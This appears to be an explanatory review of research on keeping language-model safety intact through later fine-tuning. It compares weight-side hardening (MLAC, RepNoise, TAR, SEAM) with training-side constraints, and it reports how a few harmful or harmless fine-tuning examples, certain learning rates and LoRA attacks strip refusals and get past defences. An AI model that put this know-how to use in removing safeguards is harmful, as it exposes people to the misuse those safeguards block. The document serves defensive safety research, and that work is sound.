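# Should AI safety be built into a model's weights or into the way it is trained?

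## What does it mean to put safety in the weights or in the training procedure?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, usually after the model has learned most of what it knows. The developer, a paying customer or, when the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can then train the model further for their own purposes, and this often weakens or removes the refusals.

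Researchers have tried two ways to preserve a model's safety through later training. A weight-side defence changes the weights before release, while a training-side constraint limits the later training run itself, through its objective, data or settings. Anyone who has the model also has the weight-side defence, but a training-side constraint works only if the person running the training applies it.

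### From pretraining to fine-tuning

In pretraining, developers feed the network a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. Training lowers a loss of the form

L(θ) = −Σ log p(next token | everything before it; θ)

where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over the tokens of the text. Each small adjustment on a batch of examples is a gradient step. By the end the model has picked up grammar, facts and programming, along with whatever dangerous material the text contained.

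Safety training comes next. In supervised training, the developer uses the same loss to train the model on sample conversations in which the assistant refuses harmful requests and helps with the rest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, a scoring system based on human preferences rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, often with a learning rate (how much each step changes the weights) ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining. Safety training is itself fine-tuning, and problems begin when somebody fine-tunes the model again.

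That second round can be full fine-tuning, which may change every weight, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA correction of rank 32 needs only 262,144, or 1.6% as many. This reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning and lets people share the corrections, known as adapters, as separate files.

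### Why a few examples undo a refusal

Fine-tuning on a few examples can undo much of a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. The share of test requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten different examples that none of the moderation tools they tried flagged, and the share still reached 87.3%.

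Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, though less. One pass over Alpaca, a standard collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. GPT-3.5's starting figures differ between datasets because the team used a different system prompt for each. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more.

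Later models show the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, with harsher settings than Qi's team had used. Harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the fine-tuning had hurt its general ability as well as its refusals. The loss of safety is easier to separate from general damage in Qwen2.5-7B, whose harmful answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. When the Llama model was fine-tuned with LoRA instead, its rate of harmful answers was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. The team tested no model larger than 8 billion weights, so it remains open how far these figures carry over to frontier models.

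Ten or a hundred fine-tuning examples can undo safety training on thousands, perhaps because safety training changes the model very little. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small networks whose workings they could examine in detail. They trained a model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. The model could appear to lose the old skill, but when the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored it. The ability was still there, under a thin transformation they call a wrapper. If refusal is such a wrapper, someone can remove it by accident while training the model for an unrelated task.

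*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) reached a related conclusion about safety training, which is very different from letter-counting. The paper also used synthetic data, and found that supervised training, preference optimization and unlearning all changed the weights only minimally, just enough to make the network process unsafe inputs separately from safe ones.

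A second line of work locates the thin part in the answer itself. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with the pretrained models they came from, position by position, on harmful answers. Their yardstick was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next token v. It is zero where the models agree and grows as they part. (KL anchors, which hold a model close to a reference during fine-tuning, penalize this same quantity.) The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had mostly taught the models how to open a reply. A companion test supports this reading: when the researchers started the answers of a Llama-2 model without safety training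 with the words "I cannot", its harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4%.

Nothing in ordinary safety training pushes refusal behavior beyond the opening tokens of an answer. People who write sample answers don't begin a harmful one and then break off to refuse. Under RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal is rarely penalized, because it rarely produces a harmful opening. Harmful fine-tuning has its strongest effect on the opening tokens, where the refusal is. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

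*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. It found little sign that this makes them decide later or more carefully whether to refuse. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the first thinking token could predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. These results concern when the model decides and don't show how easily fine-tuning overturns the decision.

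Researchers agree less on which part of the network produces refusals. Guo's team argue that fine-tuning disturbs a narrow pathway in the last layers that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. When they copied the last layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one, they recovered 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the next token depends almost entirely on the last layer's state. Their repair experiment is stronger evidence. After a 100-example fine-tuning run, training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had erased what the model knew about harmful requests.

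They also tested a rival explanation, that certain harmless examples push the weights against safety. When they chose the 100 examples that did this least, according to one ranking method, the harmful-answer rate fell from 76.2% to 52.7%. So the choice of data matters, but careful selection did not preserve the model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists another possible explanation, an "elasticity" that pulls a model back towards its pretraining because there is far more pretraining data than safety data.

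Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found that the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five open models were not specific to safety. Updates along these directions strengthened both useful and harmful behaviour, and removing them from a contaminated fine-tuning run reduced harmfulness only together with usefulness. This complicates any account that locates safety in a particular part of the weights, and it weakens the case for protecting a "safety region" while letting customers train everything else. The tests covered only linear subspaces, so a narrow bottleneck for refusal could still exist.

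### Refusing and not knowing

None of these accounts describes safety training as removing dangerous knowledge. A model may fail to provide a dangerous recipe because it refuses to or because it never learned the recipe, and a user who sees only its answers may not be able to tell which. Further training distinguishes the two cases, because a model should recover a suppressed ability faster than it can learn a new one.

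Jain, Kirk and colleagues ran a small version of this test on models that write children's stories. They pretrained some models on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they used a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. One suppression method gives the fairest comparison because it left the models writing twists in 12% of stories, the same rate as the control. After 30 steps of retraining, those models had reached 44% and 56%, depending on the learning rate, while the control had reached 31%. After 3,000 steps, the control had reached 81%, level with the others. Leaving twists out of pretraining therefore slowed learning but did not prevent it. A body of technical knowledge should take longer to learn than plot twists, which are easy, but how much longer would have to be measured.

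*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for open-weight models, distinguishes safeguards that rely on the model refusing requests from those that rely on it lacking the knowledge to answer them. Unlearning is training after pretraining that aims to remove a chosen body of knowledge, so that a model that would refuse to give the information no longer has it.

### Before release, during fine-tuning, after it

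Surveys sort the defences by when they act. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes alignment, fine-tuning and post-fine-tuning stages, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same division.

Alignment-stage defences put safety in the weights. Several of them, including RepNoise and TAR, simulate a harmful fine-tuning run and adjust the weights until such a run fails. Domenic Rosati and colleagues state the goal formally in *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*. Given a dataset that exemplifies some harmful behaviour and a loss that measures how well a model imitates it, the defender looks for weights from which ordinary training cannot push the loss below a chosen threshold, or can do so only with great effort. They also make the strong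 assumption that the defender has no access to the model once it is released or stolen, so the defence must be in place beforehand. But *Antibody* (2026) points out that the developer does this work only once, however many people fine-tune the model later.

Fine-tuning-stage defences change the training run, for example by mixing refusal examples into the data or penalising drift from the original model. Post-fine-tuning defences repair any harm the run has done to the model. *Antibody* notes that repair has an advantage for companies that sell fine-tuning, because other defences may hold only under certain training settings and a repair step gives the company more control over what it releases. Repair alters the weights, but someone has to choose to apply it to each fine-tuned copy, so in that respect it belongs with the training-side constraints. Hossain and colleagues conclude that defences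 during or after fine-tuning require central control of that process, and therefore suit commercial services far better than downloadable models.

Data filtering constrains training, but it can also put safety in the weights. Deep Ignorance removed dangerous biology from the text before pretraining, so every downloaded copy of its models has the same gap in its knowledge. Filtering the data for a later fine-tuning run leaves the original weights unchanged, and it works only where a provider runs the job and can inspect what customers submit. Even then, harmful data can get through. In the 2023 experiments, OpenAI's deployed moderation stopped none of the 100 harmful examples. A stricter check that used GPT-4 as the judge caught all of them but missed the ten innocuous-looking ones. Filters for harmful content also can't prevent harmless data from eroding a model's safety.

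| Safeguard | When it acts | Who has to carry it out | Present in a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Before pretraining | Developer | Yes |
| Hardening or unlearning | Before release | Developer | Yes |
| Filtering fine-tuning data | Before a fine-tuning run | Whoever runs the job | No |
| Penalties, added safety examples | During the run | Whoever runs the job | No |
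| Repair | After the run | Whoever holds the fine-tuned model | No |

### Accident, hostile customer, hostile holder of the weights

Whether a safeguard is useful depends on who is training the model and what they want. In the mildest case, the model's safety training erodes by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the model's original safety training and never checks whether it survived. Such a company wants the safeguard to last, so it will accept a constraint on training if the constraint is light, and it will gladly run a repair step.

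A hostile customer who wants to remove a model's safeguards through a fine-tuning API has no direct access to the weights. The provider keeps them on its own servers, picks the training algorithm, can inspect the data and can test the result before anyone uses it. In the 2023 experiments, the customer controlled only the dataset and the number of passes over it, but that was enough to remove the safeguards. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that the defences then in use remained ineffective against harmful training disguised as harmless data.

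OpenAI is now winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service, and existing active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a customer notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum. Other companies are selling services that give customers more control. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, for example, offers hosted training of open models in which the customer writes the training loop and owns the resulting model. The provider still supplies the machines but no longer sets the training objective, which removes much of what made the API defensible.

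The hardest case is a hostile person who has the weights, through public release or theft. They can train the model on anything for as long as they can pay, and can directly alter its internal activations, with no provider in a position to stop them. Release is also irreversible, as the open-weight developer Thinking Machines acknowledges in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), so a developer cannot recall a model if its safeguards fail. But a developer can test beforehand how capable a modified model might become. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them for maximum capability in biology and cybersecurity, and reported in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* that they still fell short of o3, its own closed model of the time.

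Some cases fall between these. Li and colleagues describe attackers who slip bad examples into someone else's training data or publish a doctored adapter for others to download. The person running the training is honest and would welcome a safeguard.

### What researchers measure

The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote 330 such requests in 11 categories, had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and counted only answers that scored 5. Other teams use other judges and thresholds. Hossain and colleagues instead report the average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model complied. A harmful-answer rate of 75% in one paper is therefore not equivalent to a StrongREJECT score of 0.75 in another.

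That measure concerns willingness. The usual test for knowledge is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous expertise. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may answer every harmful request without giving any useful help, and only a knowledge test will reveal that gap.

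Tamper resistance can be measured by how many gradient steps, how much data or how much money it takes to bring the harmful behaviour or knowledge back. Steps are the most common unit, but step counts are hard to compare because a step on ten examples takes much less work than a step on a thousand. The ten-example run on Llama-2 took five steps. Reported resistance also depends on who tests it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred.

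The last measure is how much general ability the model loses, which matters for both defences and attacks. A defence that badly weakens the model is impractical for the developer, and an attack that does so has achieved little, even if the model now agrees to everything. In Guo's experiments, a Llama model fully fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples gave harmful answers 71.2% of the time, but its MMLU score dropped to 28.0%, barely above guessing. To exclude models this badly damaged, Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam.

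## How can weights be hardened before release?

Ordinary safety training leaves a model only a few gradient steps away from harmful behaviour. Hardening means trying to find weights that perform about as well at release, but on which harmful fine-tuning works slowly, fails or ruins the model.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea for language models in *Self-Destructing Models*. They argued that licences and access rules become ineffective once weights are public, and wanted a last line of defence in the weights themselves. Weights can become public even when a developer restricts access. Meta gave its Llama model only to people who had agreed to its terms, but someone soon posted it on BitTorrent. In the team's method, called task blocking, a developer names a harmful task in advance and trains the model so that adapting it to that task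 takes an attacker as much work as training a new network from scratch.

They measured the attacker's head start as

E(n) = (best score from the released model with n examples) − (best score from a randomly initialized network with the same n examples)

where "best" covers all the training settings the attacker can afford to try. If E(n) is zero or less, the attacker gains nothing from the pretraining. This is a modest goal, since an attacker with enough data can still learn the task from scratch.

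Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), runs one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, a copy of the model plays the attacker and trains on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop then updates the original weights θ:

θ ← θ − η ∇[ ℓ_useful − (1/K) Σ ℓ_harmful(k) ]

Here η is the learning rate, ∇ is the gradient (the slope of a loss with respect to each weight) and ℓ_harmful(k) is the copy's loss on the harmful task after k steps. Each update improves the original model on the useful task and raises the copy's loss on the harmful task throughout the simulated attack.

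Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a set of professional biographies. They trained the model to stay good at identifying each person's profession but be hard to fine-tune to identify their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a blank network learned the gender task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples. An attacker that tried 50 combinations of settings and trained for up to 1,000 steps did about as well with the blocked model as with a blank network, at every dataset size. Sixteen inner steps of simulated fine-tuning were enough to achieve this. With no inner steps, the method reduces to an older technique that removes only what the model currently encodes, and it gave no protection. The profession task was part of the training objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether the blocked model could still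 learn other useful tasks.

### Four conditions for an immunized model

A model can resist harmful training and still be useless, so resistance alone is a poor test of hardening. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, sets four conditions for a successful defense.

Resistance comes first. Let f be a measure of harmfulness, φ the highest level the defender will accept, and M*(t) the hardened model after t steps of harmful training. Strong resistance requires

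f(M*(t)) ≤ φ for every t

so that no amount of training succeeds. Weak resistance requires only that the attacker needs more steps than they can afford. Either version rules out ordinary safety training. Most methods aim for the weak version. A recent one in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

Stability means that the hardened model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Without this condition, a developer could make a model extremely tamper-resistant by replacing its weights with random numbers, which would also make it useless. Rosati's team add that hardening should not make a model easier to trick with prompts.

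Generalization requires a defence to work against examples the defender didn't use, since an attacker will bring different ones. In-domain generalization covers new examples of the same kind of harm. Cross-domain generalization, which covers a different kind of harm, is harder. For example, a developer might harden a model using toxic comments and then face an attacker who trains it to answer dangerous questions.

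Trainability requires the hardened model to learn harmless tasks about as well, and in about as many steps, as the original. Rosati's team treat this condition as optional, because a model that resists all further learning would still be safe from harmful fine-tuning. But they expect that people who wanted to fine-tune such a model for harmless tasks would press for ways to undo the defence.

The conditions apply only to supervised fine-tuning by someone who can't afford to train a comparable model from scratch. Within that scope, the paper recommends testing defences at learning rates from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it, and against attacks designed to exploit knowledge of the defence.

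### RepNoise: turning harmful representations into noise

Rosati's group then built a method to meet its own conditions. As text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations or a representation, which the next layer uses. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, suspected that harmful fine-tuning works so quickly because safety training leaves the representations of harmful text intact. Their method, RepNoise, tries to make those representations look like random noise, so that fine-tuning has little to build on. The loss is

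L = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss on safe answers. The last is the same loss on harmful answers, but with a minus sign, so training increases it and makes those answers less likely. The middle term measures how far the activations for harmful text are from Gaussian noise. This distance is a KL divergence in the theory, but in practice the team used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two sets of samples directly.

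Each training step uses harmful questions, each paired with a harmful and a safe answer. RepNoise masks the words that the two versions share, mainly the question, so that the model can still process the questions it should refuse. It then computes the noise and ascent terms at every layer, combines them with the stability term and updates the weights. The team used the logarithm of the ascent term because the term can grow very large.

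The argument for the noise term comes from information theory. If X is the input text, Z its representation and Y the output, and the output depends on the input only through Z, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A representation that carried no information about a harmful text could not support a specific answer to it. Making harmful answers less likely can leave Z untouched, and then fine-tuning only has to reconnect it to the output. An experiment supports using both terms. Without the noise term, a strong attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.71, against 0.12 for the full method. Without the ascent term, even a weak attack raised it to 0.77, well above the 0.47 of an undefended model.

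### A test against a defender who controls the training

The main tests used Llama-2-7b-chat and BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. The attacks used 1,000 or 10,000 examples at three learning rates. A classifier then scored the attacked model's answers to unseen questions, with 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful.

Security Vectors, a method by Xin Zhou and colleagues, changes the fine-tuning procedure, so the defender must control the fine-tuning run. The defender first trains a LoRA adapter on harmful data, then keeps it active but frozen while training the rest of the model on the customer's data. Because the adapter already predicts harmful answers well, the loss on them is low, and training on them changes the main weights little. The defender can then switch the adapter off.

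| Defence | Low rate, 1,000 examples | Low rate, 10,000 | Medium rate, 1,000 | Medium rate, 10,000 | High rate, 1,000 | High rate, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More safety training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Security Vectors | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

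All four models scored 0.05 before the attacks. Training on 10,000 additional refusals gave no protection. Security Vectors did slightly better than RepNoise at the lowest learning rate but much worse at the higher ones.

The test by Rosati and colleagues shows that a weight-side defence can do well with no one supervising the training, at least under favourable conditions. The conditions were favourable because RepNoise had trained on the same examples that the attacker used. The test does not establish that hardened weights beat control over training, since Rosati and colleagues implemented a simplified Security Vectors because the original paper did not give enough detail about part of its optimization. A company that controls the run also usually controls the learning rate, and could keep it low, where Security Vectors worked well.

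### How RepNoise did on the other conditions

A fairer test of generalization gave similar results. When the researchers left one of five categories of harm, such as crime or privacy violations, out of the defence and attacked with examples from that category, the harmfulness score stayed between 0.00 and 0.14, against 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model. These examples still came from BeaverTails, however. When the researchers attacked with 100 of the 330 questions that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had written, the score reached 0.74, compared with only 0.06 for 100 BeaverTails examples. Adding the other 230 questions to the defence brought it back down to 0.01. So RepNoise can protect against a new source of harmful questions once the defender has examples from it, but defenders can't collect examples from every source in advance.

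Hardening lowered scores on most standard benchmarks by one or two points out of 100. The MMLU score, for instance, fell from 46% to 45%. Those benchmarks don't measure how the model handles harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. On these questions, full compliance fell from 88% to 71%, and the model partially refused many of the questions it had previously answered in full.

On five tasks that involve turning text into structured data, the hardened model learned as well as the original. But harmless training sometimes weakened the defence. After the model was trained on one of these tasks, which used Dutch and English news reports, a mild attack raised its harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the same attack without that training.

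RepNoise was also fragile. Stronger attacks than those in the table raised the score to 0.74. More worryingly, the outcome depended on the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the order of the data and other chance elements of training. The published results use seed 42. In a separate table, two other seeds gave scores of 0.75 and 0.77 under the strongest of the standard attacks, though the paper's text describes one of these seeds as more robust than those scores suggest. Doubling the learning rate of the hardening run, or going through its data twice, also made the defence fail. A developer could search for a setting that works, but would then need convincing evidence that it also works against attacks not used in the search.

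It is also unclear whether RepNoise removes harmful information. The team trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless text using only the model's activations. For an early version of RepNoise, these classifiers were noticeably less accurate than for the original model, which fits the theory that the information is removed. For the version behind the main results, their average accuracy fell by only 0.003, a difference that could be chance. The model could have lost the details of dangerous answers even if its activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text, so this result does not refute the theory, but it leaves the reason for RepNoise's success unsettled. Changes to the early layers do matter, because the defence failed completely when the team kept the first ten layers fixed during hardening.

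### TAR: rehearsing the attack

RepNoise changes the model's representations, based on a theory of why later training should then fail. TAR (tampering attack resistance) instead simulates that training, as Henderson's approach does. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a far larger model than BERT-tiny.

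TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, either refusal training or unlearning. Then it repeats the following cycle:

1. Choose several simulated attacks and let each one fine-tune a copy of the model, typically for 64 steps.
2. Measure how unsafe each attacked copy has become.
3. Update the original weights so that the same attacks would leave the copies safer, while also preserving the original's general abilities.

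The whole procedure minimizes

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E averages over the simulated attacks, L_TR is a loss that is low when the attacked copy is safe, and the two λs set the balance between safety and ability. The retention term is

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ; x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

which combines the usual language-modelling loss on ordinary text x with a penalty for moving the model's activations h away from those of the starting model θ₀.

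Computing the exact gradient would require tracing the effect of every original weight through all 64 steps of an attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed change added to the weights, so it can compute the gradient at the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original.

Choosing L_TR proved harder than it sounds. MLAC had simply maximized the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss shot up for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back, so a slightly more patient attacker would have succeeded. For hazardous knowledge they therefore maximized entropy instead:

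H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the attacked copy gives to each possible next token v. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, which means the copy's predictions give no information about how the hazardous text continues. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at all 64 steps. For refusals, the team used a preference loss that favours refusing over answering.

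### What TAR achieved and what it cost

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test that also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. They attacked each model in up to 26 ways, varying the data, the optimizer, the learning rate and the type of fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy after the attacks (guessing scores 25%) and includes RMU, an existing unlearning method, for comparison.

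| Subject | No defence | RMU, before attack | RMU, after | TAR, before attack | TAR, after | General ability, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

These results were striking at the time because fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, but little of what TAR had. However, TAR reduced general ability by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with one or two for RMU. In the biology case, the model lost almost a fifth of its original general ability score. That score excludes the MMLU subjects closest to biosecurity, so the damage extended well beyond the knowledge TAR was supposed to block. A developer competing for users would find such a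 loss hard to accept.

TAR helped much less with refusals. After five kinds of attack, the hardened model complied with 63.9% of harmful test requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. (The 63.9% is from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7%.) The score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR beat the other defences in the comparison, but a model that complies with more than 60% of harmful requests still isn't safe.

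TAR was also less reliable than its averages suggest against LoRA and similar methods, and against some learning rates absent from the simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues believed that developers could fix these weaknesses by adding the missing attacks to the simulation, and showed an example. But an attacker can still try something the simulation doesn't include. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, later found the same dependence on the simulated attacker in four immunization methods, mostly on image models.

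Two versions of the TAR paper differ on how much fine-tuning TAR's safeguards can withstand. According to the abstract of a preprint version, attackers cannot remove them "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 changes "thousands" to "hundreds". The preprint mentions attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but its attacks ran for 500 by default, so "hundreds" better describes most of the evidence.

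### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

In some of Rosati's experiments on other models, harmfulness scores were very low because the attacked model no longer produced coherent sentences. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method intended to cause this collapse. An attacker can still train the model on harmful data, but SEAM is designed to make that training destroy the model's general ability.

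SEAM works with two gradients. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary, useful ones. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so an attacker moves them in the direction −g_a. If g_b points the opposite way from g_a, the same movement makes the model worse at useful tasks. SEAM therefore minimizes the cosine of the angle between them:

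L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

This is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

A model with only two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Suppose both start at 0 and the loss on the harmful task is

H = ½[(x − 3)² + (y − 4)²]

Its gradient at the start is (−3, −4), so harmful training moves the weights towards (3, 4). In an ordinary model, let the loss on useful tasks be

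U = ½(0.8x − 0.6y + 0.5)²

with a starting gradient of (0.4, −0.3). The cosine is then 0, because (−3)(0.4) + (−4)(−0.3) = 0. In the hardened model, let it be

U* = ½(0.6x + 0.8y + 0.5)²

with a starting gradient of (0.3, 0.4). Now the cosine is −1. An attacker who trains with a learning rate of 0.1 gets these results:

| Steps of harmful training | Weights (x, y) | Harmful-task loss H | Useful-task loss, ordinary model | Useful-task loss, hardened model |
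|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 12.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | (0.30, 0.40) | 10.13 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 10 | (1.95, 2.61) | 1.52 | 0.125 | 7.06 |

The ordinary model learns the harmful task without getting worse at useful ones. The hardened model learns it just as fast, but its loss on useful tasks grows more than fiftyfold. If an attacker stops after one step, useful performance suffers less, but the model has learned very little of the harmful task. Harmless training still works. One step on the useful task lowers the hardened model's useful loss from 0.125 to 0.101 and slightly raises its harmful loss, from 12.50 to 12.75.

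Real models have billions of weights, which gives an attacker more ways to change them. Unless the two gradients are exactly opposed, some small step lowers both losses. An attacker who trains on harmful and useful data together is in effect looking for such steps, so a good test of SEAM has to include this attack.

The full loss has two more parts:

L = L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd

L_ul raises the loss on harmful answers, much like the ascent term in RepNoise, so that an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more in the process. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests. When the researchers left out L_up, the model scored close to chance on general tests. When they left out L_sd, which produces the opposed gradients, attacks no longer damaged the model's general ability. This confirms that the opposed gradients cause the damage.

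Minimizing L_sd requires knowing how the gradients themselves change as the weights change. That information is in the Hessian, a table with one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SEAM only needs the product of the Hessian with one particular direction δ, which it estimates from two gradients:

Hessian · δ ≈ [g(θ + εδ) − g(θ)] / ε

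where ε is a small number. The team set it to 0.001, since much larger or smaller values made the estimate unreliable. Even with this shortcut, including L_sd roughly tripled the time needed for hardening.

### SEAM's results

Wang and colleagues hardened Llama-2-7b with 4,000 harmful examples, refusals to the same requests, and 4,000 ordinary instructions. They then attacked it with 1,000 new harmful examples at five learning rates. They used the same kind of harmfulness score as Rosati's team, expressed as a percentage, and measured ability as the average score on four standard benchmarks. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

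| Learning rate of the attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Second | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| Third | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| Fourth | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Highest | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The model stayed safe and kept most of its ability after weak attacks, but strong attacks left it producing strings of disconnected words. Before any attack, hardening had lowered its ability score by less than one point, and the hardened model learned four harmless tasks about as well as the original. TAR reduced ability much more, although the two papers used different models and tests.

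Hardening reduced ability more in newer models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.3 points from hardening alone, falling from 61.5% to 55.2%. The protection was also less complete than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%, and say that none of the attacks in their main series achieved this. Three results elsewhere in the paper do meet that definition. Under one attack Llama 3.1 8B reached 12.6% harmfulness with 35.5% ability, and under another Llama 3.2 3B reached 17.5% with 40.4%. In the third case, Llama-2 was hardened against seven categories of harm and attacked with the other seven, and at the lowest learning rate it reached 11.7% harmfulness with its ability almost intact. All three harmfulness scores are still far below those of the undefended models, which were 78.0%, 77.4% and 27.1% respectively.

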